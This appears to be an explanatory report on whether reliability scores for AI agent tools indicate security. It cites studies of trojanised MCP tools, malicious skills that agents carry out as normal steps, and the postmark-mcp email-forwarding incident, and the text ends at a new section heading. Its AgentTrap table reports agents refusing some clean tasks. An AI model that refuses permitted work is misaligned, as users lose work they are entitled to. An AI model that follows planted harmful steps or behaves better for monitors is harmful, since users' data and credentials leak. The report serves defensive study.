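# Whether uptime and success rate are adequate proxies for the security of AI agent tools

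## What do uptime and success rate measure, and what does security mean for an agent tool?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps of a task. It interacts with the outside world mostly through agent tools, meaning software that it calls to fetch data or to act. A tool might be a web service that returns exchange rates, a connector to a company database, a package that edits spreadsheets, or a skill (a folder of instructions and scripts that the agent loads when a task needs it). Thousands of these tools are available, often from authors the user has never heard of. Several directories now publish scores for them, and many of these scores are based largely on reliability metrics, such as how often the tool is reachable, how often its calls succeed, and how fast it responds. Anyone can collect these metrics easily, without reading the tool's code.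 The question is whether they can stand in for security, which is much harder to measure.

### How an agent finds and calls a tool

The common protocol for connecting agents to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server. Users and developers typically find servers in a registry, a public directory that gives each server's name, a description and either a package to install or a web address. The agent's application connects to the server and requests a list of its tools, which includes each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of its inputs. The model reads this list and, when it picks a tool, writes out the tool's name and arguments. The application sends the call, the server runs its code, and the result is added to the text the model is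 working from. The tool's author therefore supplies text that the model reads both before the first call and after every call.

A tool's access depends on where it runs. A server installed on the user's laptop runs as an ordinary program and, unless it is sandboxed, can do whatever the user can do, including opening documents, reading the passwords and access keys that other programs store in configuration files, and sending data to any machine on the internet. A remote server runs on its operator's hardware and cannot directly read the user's disk, but it receives every argument the agent sends, along with any access token the user has granted, and its operator controls what it returns to the agent. Kumar's *We Scored 14,800+ MCP Servers on Behavioral Trust. Here's What We Found* lists executing code, querying databases, moving money and managing infrastructure among the things agents now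 do autonomously through MCP servers.

### Uptime, success rate and latency

Uptime is the share of checks, or of time, in which a tool is reachable. Success rate is the share of calls that return what the measurer counts as a valid response. In symbols:

uptime = checks that got an answer / all checks

success rate = valid responses / all calls

Latency is the time between a request and its response. People usually report it as a mean and a 95th percentile (p95), the time within which 95% of calls finish.

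A monitor probes a hypothetical currency-conversion tool every five minutes for a day, and the tool answers 285 of the 288 probes. Agents send it 200 calls the same day, and 190 return a response of the expected form. 180 of the calls take 40 milliseconds and the other 20 take 900, so the p95 latency is 900 milliseconds and the mean is 126, although no single call took 126 milliseconds. Comparing the 190 well-formed responses with the true exchange rates shows that 12 are wrong.

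| Who measures | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An outside probe | The server answers | 285/288 = 99.0% |
| The calling agents' logs | The response has the expected form | 190/200 = 95.0% |
| A check against the true rates | The answer is right | 178/200 = 89.0% |

All three figures are accurate for the same tool on the same day. The probe gives every five minutes equal weight, so fifteen minutes offline lowers that day's uptime by about one percentage point, however busy the tool is at the time. If the server requires a login and the probe has none, the probe can establish little more than that something is there. The logs give more weight to periods when the tool is used more. They also include callers' mistakes, since an agent that sends malformed arguments gets an error and may record it as the tool's failure. Checking the outcome comes closest to measuring what the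 user cares about, but it requires an independent source for the right answer, which nobody has for most calls.

A recorded success can fall well short of a sound one. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) reports on 84 agent runs that a benchmark of professional tasks had recorded as passes. Each run was checked for whether the benchmark's own grader reproduced the pass when rerun on the saved output, whether the answer came from computation that could be traced in the record, whether the agent's closing claim matched what happened, and whether five repetitions landed in the same score band. Only 19 of the 84 passes (22.6%) met all four conditions. The other 65 answers may still be correct, since a run also fails if its repetitions vary or if nobody can rerun the grader offline. The study measured whole runs rather than single tool calls, so the percentage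 doesn't apply directly to tools. But in a tool's log, too, "success" means whatever the logger decided to count.

The reliability of an agent is also a different quantity from the reliability of a tool it uses. Suppose a tool fails on 20% of calls, independently each time, and the agent tries up to three times. The agent then goes without an answer in only 0.8% of cases, and its user may never learn how poor the tool is. The main work on the agent's side comes from Princeton University, where Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks with twelve metrics under four headings:

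- Consistency covers whether repeated runs agree in outcome, in the mix of actions, in their order and in the resources they use.
- Robustness covers how much accuracy survives injected tool faults, changes of data format and rephrased instructions.
- Predictability covers the agent's stated confidence: its calibration, its power to separate successes from failures, and a score that combines the two.
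- Safety covers how often the agent breaks a set constraint and how severe the harm is when it does.

Outcome consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five gets 0.36, and an agent that fails every time gets a perfect 1. A less accurate agent can therefore score higher on reliability. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an agent with 27.6% accuracy has an overall reliability of 0.76, and one with 52.8% accuracy has 0.73. Rabanser and colleagues leave adversarial attacks out of scope. They also exclude safety from the overall score, which averages only consistency, robustness and predictability, because an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

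### One published trust score, step by step

For tools, a trust score is a single published number, and Dominion Observatory, a service that scores MCP servers, has described in some detail how it arrives at one. According to Dominion Observatory's *What Is an MCP Server Trust Score?* (2026), the number runs from 0 to 100 and starts from four measurements:

1. Uptime, which the service tracks continuously.
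2. Latency, both mean and p95. The best servers average under 50 milliseconds, and above 500 an agent's performance suffers badly.
3. Success rate, the percentage of calls that return a valid response. The best servers reach 98% or more.
4. Behavioural consistency, which drops if a server slows down from one week to the next or starts to return a different response format.

These four make up a runtime score R. A static score M comes from registry metadata, the completeness of the documentation and activity on GitHub, the site where most open-source authors keep their code. The total is

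trust score = 0.7 × R + 0.3 × M

The post doesn't give weights for the four measurements inside R, so an outsider cannot work out the currency tool's score from its uptime and latency. But an outsider can still calculate the score for given values of M and R. A server with full marks for documentation (M = 100) and a poor runtime record (R = 40) gets 58. A server with a perfect runtime record (R = 100) and no points on the static side (M = 0) gets 70.

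That last figure matters because 70 is the threshold in the sample code that Dominion Observatory offers to developers who want to block untrusted servers automatically. Under the 70/30 formula, a server can therefore pass on reliability alone. However, Dominion Observatory's undated page *How Trust Scores Are Computed* gives the weights as 60% and 40%, which would give the same server a score of 60, and it would fail.

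According to the launch text on Product Hunt's *Dominion Observatory* page, the service would provide behavioural scores for every public MCP server, 14,824 of them at the time. In October 2026 it listed 47,557 projects but had runtime measurements for only 311, about 0.7%. It now rightly marks the rest as unrated.

Dominion Observatory describes trust as relying on a server to respond, to return accurate data and not to fail silently. The four measurements cover the first of these well, but none compares the returned data with the truth, so a wrong answer affects the score only if its form is also wrong. None of the listed factors tests for vulnerabilities. The closest is "authentication support", listed on the 60/40 page. The service takes this item from the server's metadata, and a server can support logins and still handle them badly.

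The score's makers acknowledge its limits. Kumar, who writes for the service, recommends scanning code for flaws as well and calls the two methods complements, although he also lists possible compromise among the things a sudden change in behaviour might reveal. The sample gate prints a notice that passing "does not guarantee safety". Other scorers are equally open about their limits. GitGenAI's *Trust Scorecard methodology*, for example, excludes code scanning, runtime audits and any check for CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities). Some scorers do include a security component in the total. The word "trust" is more of a problem, because users may well take it to cover more than the formula does.

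### What security means for a tool

Security means protecting three properties from an attacker. Confidentiality means only authorised parties can read the data. Integrity means only authorised parties can change the data or the system's behaviour. Availability means authorised parties can use the system when they need it.

If the currency tool's author adds a line that copies every argument and every access key within reach to a private server, the tool becomes trojanised, meaning that it is malicious but still does what it advertises. Its users have lost confidentiality completely, but the results stay at 99.0% for the probe, 95.0% for the logs and 89.0% for the check against true exchange rates, because all three are based only on the tool's answers, not on its other actions. Breaches of integrity are slightly easier to detect. If a payment tool changes the destination account and returns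 a well-formed receipt, the logs will show a success, but anyone who checks which account received the money will notice.

Availability is a concern of both reliability and security. In a denial-of-service attack, an attacker floods a server with requests until it stops responding, and uptime falls just as it would after a power cut. Defending against such attacks is part of security engineering, and Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* includes a chapter on them. But even for these attacks, uptime is only a partial measure of security, because a year of 99.9% uptime may reflect either strong defences or an absence of attacks.

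The two aims can also conflict. Electronic locks are a standard example, since a door that unlocks in a power failure lets people leave safely but is less secure than one that stays locked. Designers of agent tools face the same choice when, for example, a database connector loses contact with the service that verifies permissions. If the connector lets every request through, its success rate doesn't change. The secure design is to refuse every request until the connector can verify permissions again, but this sharply lowers the success rate for as long as the fault lasts.

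### Accidents and adversaries

A dangerous tool can be vulnerable or malicious, and the two need separate treatment. *Schneider on Security* gives the standard vocabulary: adversaries with motive and capability attack a system by exploiting vulnerabilities, which are unintended aspects of its design, implementation or configuration. A vulnerable tool has an honest author, and the adversary is a third party who finds the weakness. If the tool is malicious, the adversary is its author or whoever has since taken control of it, for example through a malicious update to a previously harmless package.

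How much a reliability record can show about security depends on whether a tool is malicious or was written honestly but may contain flaws. Whoever runs a malicious tool controls how it responds to probes and calls, and has every reason to make it respond well. An honest author has no such motive, and the care that keeps their server running could plausibly also keep flaws out of its code. Testing whether it does would require data on many tools.

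Both cases involve an adversary, which distinguishes security from reliability in the Google book that Hansen (2020) announced in *Introducing our new book "Building Secure and Reliable Systems"*. Reliability engineers mostly guard against events that nobody intends, such as a bad software update or a broken disk, while security engineers guard against people who look for a weak point and choose when to use it. If one request in a million exposes a flaw, a tool that handles a thousand ordinary calls a day will encounter it about once in three years and have an excellent record, but an attacker who knows the request can expose the flaw on the first try.

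*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) compares designing security protocols to programming a machine that gives answers which are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". By contrast, Murphy's computer suffers random errors and mistakes, as Schneier (2001) describes it in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*.

One of their cases closely matches the situation of agent tools. A large British bank wanted its cash machines to keep paying out at night, while the central computers were busy with other work. It therefore wrote each customer's encrypted PIN onto the card's magnetic strip, so that a machine could check the PIN without contacting the bank. Nothing tied the encrypted PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card encoder changed the account number on his own card to somebody else's, typed in his own PIN, and withdrew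 the other person's money. Each withdrawal passed the machine's checks as a valid transaction. The bank had introduced the weakness to improve availability, and had to switch to fully online processing to remove it.

Anderson and Needham also show how long such a flaw can go unnoticed. In 1978, Needham co-wrote a protocol by which two parties prove their identities to each other in three short messages. Seventeen years passed before anyone pointed out that a dishonest party whom Alice contacts in good faith can relay the messages to Bob and pass himself off as Alice. Honest users had no reason to notice the flaw, since the protocol works between them.

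Reliability can reasonably be defined to include security, but uptime and success rate do not measure it in that wider sense. Google's *Preface* to the book asks whether a system can truly count as reliable if it is not secure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts privacy breaches, unauthorised actions and unsafe tool use as failures, so a tool that leaks data is unreliable however promptly it responds. The paper also holds that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions (including adversarial ones) and evidence. For a score like the Dominion Observatory's, failure is a missing, late or malformed response, the conditions are ordinary requests from probes and agents, and the evidence comes from a rolling 30-day window. The wider claim would need a different definition of failure and different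 tests. The paper adds that evidence may lose its validity whenever the tool changes, and the operator of a remote server can change it at any time without telling anyone.

### What an adequate proxy would have to do

A proxy is a measured quantity that people use in place of one that is harder to measure. *Design Tradeoffs*, a chapter in Google's O'Reilly book, notes that no particular module in a program "implements" reliability, and security is just as hard to locate. Whether a proxy is adequate depends on how it is used, and tool scores have at least three uses, each more demanding than the one before.

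*Ranking* requires the least of a score, only that tools with higher scores are safe somewhat more often than tools with lower scores. *Screening* means rejecting every tool below some threshold, and it works if this removes a good part of the unsafe tools without rejecting too many sound ones. *Admission* means letting an agent use a tool because of its score, with no further check. This requires the share of unsafe tools among those that pass to be acceptably low, given what a tool can access.

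A tool can meet a threshold for uptime and success rate without being secure, and a secure tool can fail to meet it. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 tools, 50 are unsafe. The threshold rejects 300 tools, including 20 unsafe ones, and passes 700, including the other 30 unsafe ones.

- As a ranking the score has some value, since 6.7% of the low scorers are unsafe against 4.3% of the high scorers.
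- As a screen it is weak: it catches 20 of the 50 unsafe tools and throws out 280 sound ones to do so.
- As a ground for admission it fails. An agent that uses 20 tools picked at random from those that pass has about a 58% chance of having at least one unsafe tool among them.

Even a real correlation between reliability and security would therefore settle only the easiest of these uses. All of them occur in practice. Dominion Observatory offers a leaderboard for finding the most reliable servers in a category, and its sample gate is a screen. The tool description on Drio's *dominion-observatory MCP server* page directs agents to look up the score before calling an unknown server and to read anything above 70 as reliable. An agent that follows this description and then makes the call without checking anything else is using the score for admission.

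## Can a long record of successful calls show that a tool is not malicious?

A log of successful calls is evidence against malice only if malicious tools fail more often than benign ones. Some do. A hastily built fake meant to steal access keys may well return errors or nonsense, and a few dozen calls will probably expose it. But a trojanised tool does its advertised job, so its log looks like a benign tool's log however many calls it records.

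### Three malicious tools under Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. It is simplest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds of malice after the record = odds before × L

L = probability of this record from a malicious tool / probability of this record from an honest tool

L is called the likelihood ratio. The record makes malice less likely if L is below 1 and makes no difference if L equals 1.

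Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the tools in a registry are malicious, so the odds that a given tool is malicious start at 1 to 99. Suppose also that honest tools succeed on 98% of calls and that each call is independent of the others. The evidence from a tool's record then depends on how often malicious tools succeed.

| Malicious tool | Its success rate | Record observed | L | Probability of malice afterwards |
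|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude fake | 80% | 98 of 100 | 0.00000023 | about 1 in 430 million |
| Trojanised tool | 98% | 98 of 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Trojanised tool on better servers | 99.5% | 100 of 100 | 4.57 | 4.4% |

For the crude fake, each success multiplies the odds of malice by 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82, and each failure multiplies them by 0.20/0.02, or 10. The two failures raise the odds a hundredfold, but the 98 successes lower them by a factor of several hundred million, so the record all but rules out the crude fake.

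If a tool has a 1% chance of being trojanised before we see its record, and trojanised and honest tools both succeed on 98% of calls, each success multiplies the odds that the tool is malicious by 0.98/0.98 and each failure multiplies them by 0.02/0.02. Both ratios equal 1, so the probability stays at 1% however long the record is.

In the last row, malicious tools are more reliable than honest ones. This could happen because the owner of a malicious tool wants users to keep it installed, and may pay for better servers than a hobbyist would. A perfect record is then more typical of malicious tools, and 100 successes in 100 calls raise the probability of malice to 4.4%. That figure depends on every honest tool succeeding on exactly 98% of calls. Real tools vary, so it is not a reason to avoid tools that work well. If half of the honest tools succeed on 99.5% of calls and the other half on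 96.5%, the average is still 98%, but the same record raises the probability only to 1.9%.

A real registry would probably contain several kinds of malicious tool. Suppose 10 tools in 1,000 are malicious: 2 are crude fakes, and 8 are trojanised tools that succeed as often as benign ones. Requiring a good record eliminates the 2 fakes and leaves 8 malicious tools among 998, so the probability of malice falls from 1% to 0.8%. More successful calls cannot lower it further. The value of a record therefore depends mostly on what share of malicious tools work properly.

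### What a record without failures shows

When a tool has had no failures in n calls, statisticians use the rule of three to put a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on its failure rate. If the tool fails on a fraction p of its calls, independently each time, the probability of n clean calls in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular disaster among their patients, provided that n is above 30.

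After 1,000 clean calls, the upper bound on a tool's failure rate is 0.3%. A company whose agents make 10,000 calls a day could still see up to 30 failures a day. It would need 30,000 clean calls to lower the bound to one failure a day.

The 0.3% figure is an upper bound, and most tools with 1,000 clean calls will fall below it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds in later decisions out of caution can backfire. The paper recommends stating what is already known about the risk and using Bayes' rule to combine it with the data.

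Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, took this approach to software whose failure could kill people, such as aircraft controls. They assumed that failures arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts with no opinion about the rate. If the software has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time t is

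R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A tool that has run for 30 days without a failure thus has an even chance of lasting another 30 days, and 1 chance in 11 of lasting another 300. To establish a median time to failure of a billion hours, someone would have to watch the software run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

An observer who starts with good reasons for confidence needs less testing, but most of the confidence then comes from those reasons. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, the target is a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, so the observer essentially has to believe before the test begins that the system meets the target.

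They also point out that reliability belongs to a program in a particular environment, so a prediction from past failures holds only if future use resembles past use. Some faults appear so rarely that ordinary use will hardly ever reveal them. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. These limits apply even to software whose developers wanted it to work.

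### How an adversary breaks the assumptions

The rule of three applies to malice only if harmful calls are recorded as failures and past calls are a fair sample of future ones. A malicious tool's developer can break both conditions.

When the currency tool copies access keys while returning exchange rates, the call is logged as a success. After 1,000 successful calls, the user can be fairly confident that the tool returns a malformed response less than 0.3% of the time, but it may have stolen keys on all 1,000.

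Even if harmful calls were counted as failures, the tool's author could limit the harm to chosen users. Suppose 1,000 customers call a tool equally often, and it harms only one of them, every time that customer calls. The average rate of harm is 0.1%, and there is a 37% chance that 1,000 randomly chosen calls include none from the victim. The 0.3% bound is correct for the average customer but not for the victim, whose rate of harm is 100%.

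The author can also choose which inputs or date will trigger the harmful behaviour. A tool set to turn harmful on 1 January will have a clean record until then, however many people have used it. A remote server may be able to identify the registry's monitor by its network address or repetitive requests, and behave better for it than for other callers. If the score pools reports from callers, the author can make some of the calls to raise it.

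Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, examined how much of reliability theory carries over to security. Some concepts have obvious counterparts, such as a security breach for a failure and a vulnerability for a fault. Time is harder to carry over, because reliability engineers usually assume that a system in use is always at some risk of failing, so each hour without a failure is evidence of reliability. But a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach.

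They therefore proposed measuring the effort that attackers spend, which includes their money, time and skill. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the counterpart of the reliability function is

R(e) = P(E > e)

which is the probability that the system withstands an effort of e. On this measure, a year without a breach is good evidence if skilled people spent the year trying to break in, and very weak evidence if nobody did.

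The analogy is even weaker for harm that a tool's author has planted. Littlewood and colleagues call time in use "meaningless" for Trojan horses, because the attacker does the work before the system goes into service and can then trigger the harm with almost no effort. They suggest treating this as a separate question and estimating the probability that no planted fault got through the development process. For an agent tool, that means asking who wrote the code, who can change it and who has reviewed it.

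They add that a system's owner may never see some breaches, so even the count of past breaches can be too low. They also argue that attackers drop methods that have stopped working and invent new ones, so the mix of inputs never becomes as stable as reliability models require.

Littlewood and colleagues described their proposal as tentative. *On measurement of operational security*, by Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues, describes a pilot experiment to test whether anyone could collect the data. In another study, summarised in *Conference Report* (1996), researchers at Chalmers University in Sweden asked students to break into a system. The times between breaches appeared to follow an exponential distribution with a mean of four hours, the same pattern that simple reliability models assume for failures. So breaches may well be statistically predictable when attackers are known to be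 at work, but a log of currency conversions contains no comparable effort by attackers.

### Can any observation show that a tool is safe?

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues more generally that people can observe that something is insecure, because they can see the bad outcome, but can never observe that it is secure. A claim that a tool will do harm at some unspecified time can be confirmed but never refuted, because the harm may still happen however long the tool has behaved well.

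Herley mainly criticizes security advice, not reliability scores. If nobody can observe that something is secure, nobody can show that a precaution was unnecessary, so precautions pile up and can't be removed. He says he has used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Those years don't prove that the password is safe, but the people who call it unsafe can't name an observation that would change their minds. The argument therefore applies equally to a registry that declares every unscanned tool insecure.

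In his reply, Schneier (2016) praised the paper but did not think it entirely true. He thought people can still compare security measures and estimate their value, although this is difficult and often more of an art than a science. Bayes' rule partly supports him. An observation can lower the probability that a tool is malicious without proving the tool safe, provided it would probably have come out differently if the tool were malicious. A successful call does not meet this condition when the malicious tool also works.

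*Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos, who held that scientific theories and mathematical theorems improve as people find counterexamples to them, and argues that security claims must develop in the same way. On this view, confidence in a tool comes from competent people trying and failing to catch it doing harm, which its ordinary users don't attempt.

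### Do trojanised tools work as well as honest ones?

The argument so far assumes that a tool can carry out an attack without getting worse at its job. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MalTool* by adding one harmful behaviour to each of 5,727 real tools from public directories. They then picked 130 of these at random, covering all 13 behaviours, and ran them by hand. All 130 still did what they advertised while also carrying out the harmful behaviour.

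By the rule of three, 0 failures in 130 means that up to about 2.3% of the collection might have lost its advertised function. The rule applies here because the researchers chose the sample and the tools could not behave differently for them. The test was also fairly demanding, since the harm occurred on every call, whereas a real attacker could limit it to a few. However, it did not measure success rates over thousands of calls, so a small difference between the trojanised tools and the originals could have gone unnoticed, and L could differ slightly from 1.

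Of the 13 behaviours, 5 attack confidentiality, for example by sending the agent's files to a stranger. Another 4 attack integrity, for example by deleting records or planting false ones in the agent's memory. The remaining 4 target availability, and these are the ones that reliability metrics have the best chance of detecting:

- One delays the response by more than 60 seconds, which would be obvious in the latency figures.
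- Two take over the machine's processor or graphics chip for several seconds, which may also slow the response.
- One encrypts files that the agent needs. The tool can still answer promptly, so the agent loses availability while the tool's own figures stay good.

So at most 3 of the 13 behaviours would affect the tool's own metrics. An outside monitor couldn't detect even these if the tool runs on the user's laptop.

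### How much more does a code scan show?

Hu and colleagues also tested six scanners that examine a tool's code. VirusTotal passes files to many antivirus engines. Bandit and Semgrep search source code for risky patterns. The other three use language models and are designed for agent tools. The researchers added a combined scanner that flags a tool if any of the six does. They ran all seven on the trojanised tools and on 1,147 code repositories containing 4,846 ordinary tools.

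| Scanner | Trojanised tools missed, by behaviour | Benign repositories flagged, by category |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 98–100% | 0% |
| Bandit | 3–31% | 51–82% |
| Semgrep | 0.5–65% | 8–27% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 45–82% | 22–47% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 10–100% | 0–2% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 36–73% | 26–59% |
| All six combined | 0.5–21.5% | 51–82% |

Hu and colleagues conclude from these poor results that better defences are urgently needed. Many of the successful detections are also weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, because a scanner that flags most ordinary tools will flag most trojanised ones too. Two of the researchers read through 200 benign tools that the combined scanner had flagged and found nothing explicitly malicious.

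But even a poor scanner can be informative in a way that a call log is not. Averaged over the 13 behaviours, the combined scanner misses about 7.6% of the trojanised tools, and it flags 753 of the 1,147 benign repositories, or 66%. If a tool passes, L is therefore about 0.076/0.34, or 0.22, and a 1% probability of malice falls to about 0.2%. However, the user has to reject or investigate two thirds of the benign tools.

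The Cisco scanner has the opposite strengths. It caught only 37% of the trojanised tools on average, so a pass is weak evidence that a tool is safe. But it flagged only 7 of the benign repositories, so an alarm would raise a 1% probability that a tool is malicious to about 38%, which is easily enough to justify reading the code.

These calculations assume that the researchers' trojanised tools are typical of real ones. That is probably optimistic, because an attacker can run the same scanners before publishing and change the code until the scanners find nothing.

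### What happens when an agent uses a malicious skill?

A working tool could still produce a bad record if agents noticed the harmful step and refused to take it. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this with skills, using a benchmark of 141 tasks that each start with an ordinary request, such as editing a presentation or drafting an email. In 91 of the tasks, the skill contains a harmful step. Ten of these use widely downloaded malicious or unsafe skills from a public marketplace, and the researchers built the other 81 from popular harmless skills. The remaining 50 tasks use clean skills and measure whether the agent refuses legitimate work.

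The agents ran in a sandbox, with fake credentials and fake destinations for stolen data. For each task, the researchers specified in advance what would count as a successful attack. They tested each model with a minimal set of tools, then tested most of the models again inside an agent framework, which is software that loads skills and manages the agent's work. Depending on the combination of model and setup, attacks succeeded in between 17 and 75 of the 91 malicious tasks.

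| Model and set-up | Attack succeeded (of 91) | Agent blocked it (of 91) | Other outcomes (of 91) | Clean tasks wrongly refused (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, minimal | 17 | 30 | 44 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku, minimal | 27 | 1 | 63 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku, Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 16 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, minimal | 43 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Codex CLI | 64 | 2 | 25 | 0 |
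| Kimi K2.6, minimal | 75 | 5 | 11 | 0 |

"Other outcomes" are runs in which the attack was never triggered, left no evidence or could not be judged. In the failures that Zhuang and colleagues describe as most informative, the agents often completed the visible task and treated the harmful step as a normal part of the procedure, without having been talked into anything obviously wrong. The user gets the edited presentation, and the run would count as a success in a log of completed tasks.

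An agent's behavior on clean tasks was a poor guide to its behavior on malicious ones. Of the 14 combinations tested, 13 refused none of the 50 clean tasks, but the number of successful attacks ranged from 27 to 75 across those 13. The main results don't include task completion, which is a broader measure than refusal of clean tasks, so the comparison doesn't settle how usefulness and safety are related.

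Some evidence suggests that reliability and security can conflict. When Claude Haiku moved from the minimal set-up to Claude Code, the runs that could not be judged fell from 56 to 1, but successful attacks rose from 27 to 72. Claude Code got the agent further through the skill's instructions, which included the harmful step. The effect was mixed for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which blocked 56 attacks in Claude Code, up from 30 in the minimal set-up, while successful attacks also rose from 17 to 33.

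A skill's success rate may therefore depend on which agents use it. If blocked steps count as failed calls in a log, a malicious skill will have a lower success rate with agents that block more of its steps. The numbers will become outdated quickly, since newer models may block more. They also can't be used to estimate how common attacks are in practice, because the researchers chose the tasks to cover 16 kinds of harm about evenly.

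Scanning the skills before use was again more informative than watching them work, though the results depended heavily on the scanner. VirusTotal flagged none of the 91 malicious packages. The best existing scanner flagged 50 of them, along with 4 of the 50 clean packages. A language model instructed to look for unsafe behaviour hidden in the workflow flagged 80 malicious packages and 2 clean ones. If a skill had a 1% probability of being malicious, passing this check would lower that probability to about 0.13%. The researchers designed both the attacks and the check, so the check may perform worse against other people's attacks.

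### When does a good record count in a tool's favour?

The best argument for treating a good record as evidence against malice is economic. A dependable service costs money to run, and an owner who has spent years building up a customer base has a lot to lose from being caught. Most thieves would look for something quicker. So even if a trojanised tool can handle every call as well as a clean one, perhaps few people would bother to keep one running.

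A simple calculation shows when this works. Let V be the future profit that the owner would lose if caught, q the probability of being caught, and G the gain from the attack. A purely selfish owner stays honest as long as

q × V > G

If a tool earns its owner $500 a month and would keep doing so for another two years, V is $12,000. If the owner is certain to be caught, an attack has to bring in more than $12,000 to be worthwhile. If the probability of being caught is 10%, it only has to bring in more than $1,200. A single access key to a company's cloud account could be worth more than $12,000.

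Littlewood and colleagues also describe attackers as weighing rewards against effort, counting the consequences of detection as a negative reward. The argument is strongest for a company that trades under its own name, charges for its service and has customers who would notice a theft. With a free tool from an anonymous account, the argument is at its weakest because V may be close to zero and the owner can start again under a new name.

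Providing a good service also often costs little. The trojanised tools in the MalTool study were made by adding harmful code to useful tools that other people had written. Hu and colleagues put the cost of producing that code at between one and four US cents per tool. Hosting a remote server costs more, but a tool that runs on the user's own computer doesn't need a server from its author.

A tool's age can be better evidence than its success rate, but only if people are looking for harm. Suppose the people watching a registry have a 10% chance each month of catching and removing a working malicious tool. Only 8% of such tools would survive for two years, so a 1% probability of malice at launch would fall to about 0.08% for a tool that is still listed. If the monthly chance of being caught is only 1%, then 79% would survive, and the probability of malice would fall only to about 0.8%. If nobody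 were looking for harm, two years of successful calls would leave the probability at 1%. A malicious tool that stays harmless until a particular date would survive until then whether or not anyone was looking.

The same caution applies to a tool author's history. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method whose first n products all succeeded. For an observer who starts with no opinion, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 95% after 20 successes. The formula treats each product as an independent trial with the same chance of success, but an attacker can publish 20 harmless tools so that people will install a malicious one next.

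The economic argument also holds only if the person who earned the reputation still controls the tool. Someone who buys an established tool, or steals the account that publishes it, gets its record of successful calls and may have no interest in protecting that record.

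## Which dependable tools turned out to be unsafe?

Since 2025, security researchers have reported a series of tools that worked well but were unsafe to use. Some were malicious, and others were legitimate tools with serious flaws. Nobody appears to have published uptime or success figures for them from the time of the incidents, so we can only infer what a monitor would have recorded, based on how each tool worked.

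The Claude Code extension and codexui-android are not agent tools in the strict sense, because people use them to operate a coding agent and the agent doesn't call them. But they reach users through the same kinds of registry as agent tools and run with the same access to the user's files and passwords.

### postmark-mcp

Postmark, a service that companies use to send email from their software, offers an MCP server on GitHub that lets agents send messages and fill in templates. In September 2025, a developer with no connection to the company copied this code and published it as postmark-mcp on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Postmark had never published its server there. Version 1.0.16 of the copy added a single line that secretly copied the developer on every email the tool sent, while the emails still reached their intended recipients.

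Koi, the security company that discovered the change, says the tool had worked flawlessly for 15 versions, and Postmark says the developer "built trust over 15 versions". The Hacker News (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and version 1.0.16 to 17 September, so the good record had lasted only two days. Users' trust must have come mostly from elsewhere, such as the familiar name or the developer, who had 31 other packages on npm and a GitHub profile under a real name. The case is weak evidence about the danger of trusting long records, which it is often used to illustrate, and much better evidence that a tool can do harm without getting worse at its job.

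Koi's automated system flagged version 1.0.16 because its behaviour had changed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September, eight days after the harmful version came out. The next day, OSV added the package to its public database of flawed and malicious software as *MAL-2025-47604* (2025). The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but copies that people had already installed went on forwarding email.

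An uptime monitor would have had nothing to probe, since the package ran on each user's own computer. The agent's log would have recorded a success for every email sent. Koi writes of the agent, "All it sees is a functioning email tool." The extra recipient did appear in the logs of outgoing email, which Koi advises users to search, but a success rate doesn't measure where messages go.

The number of victims is uncertain. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in active use, and estimated that about 300 organisations were together leaking between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. The Hacker News counted 1,643 downloads in total, only slightly more than Koi's weekly figure. Automated scanners and mirrors also download packages, so the real number of organisations may be well below 300.

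Tools need separate checks for malicious code and vulnerabilities. ReversingLabs' scan of a later version of *postmark-mcp*, 1.0.18, found malware but no known vulnerabilities. Both findings can be right, because the thief was the tool's own author and didn't need to exploit a vulnerability.

### codexui-android

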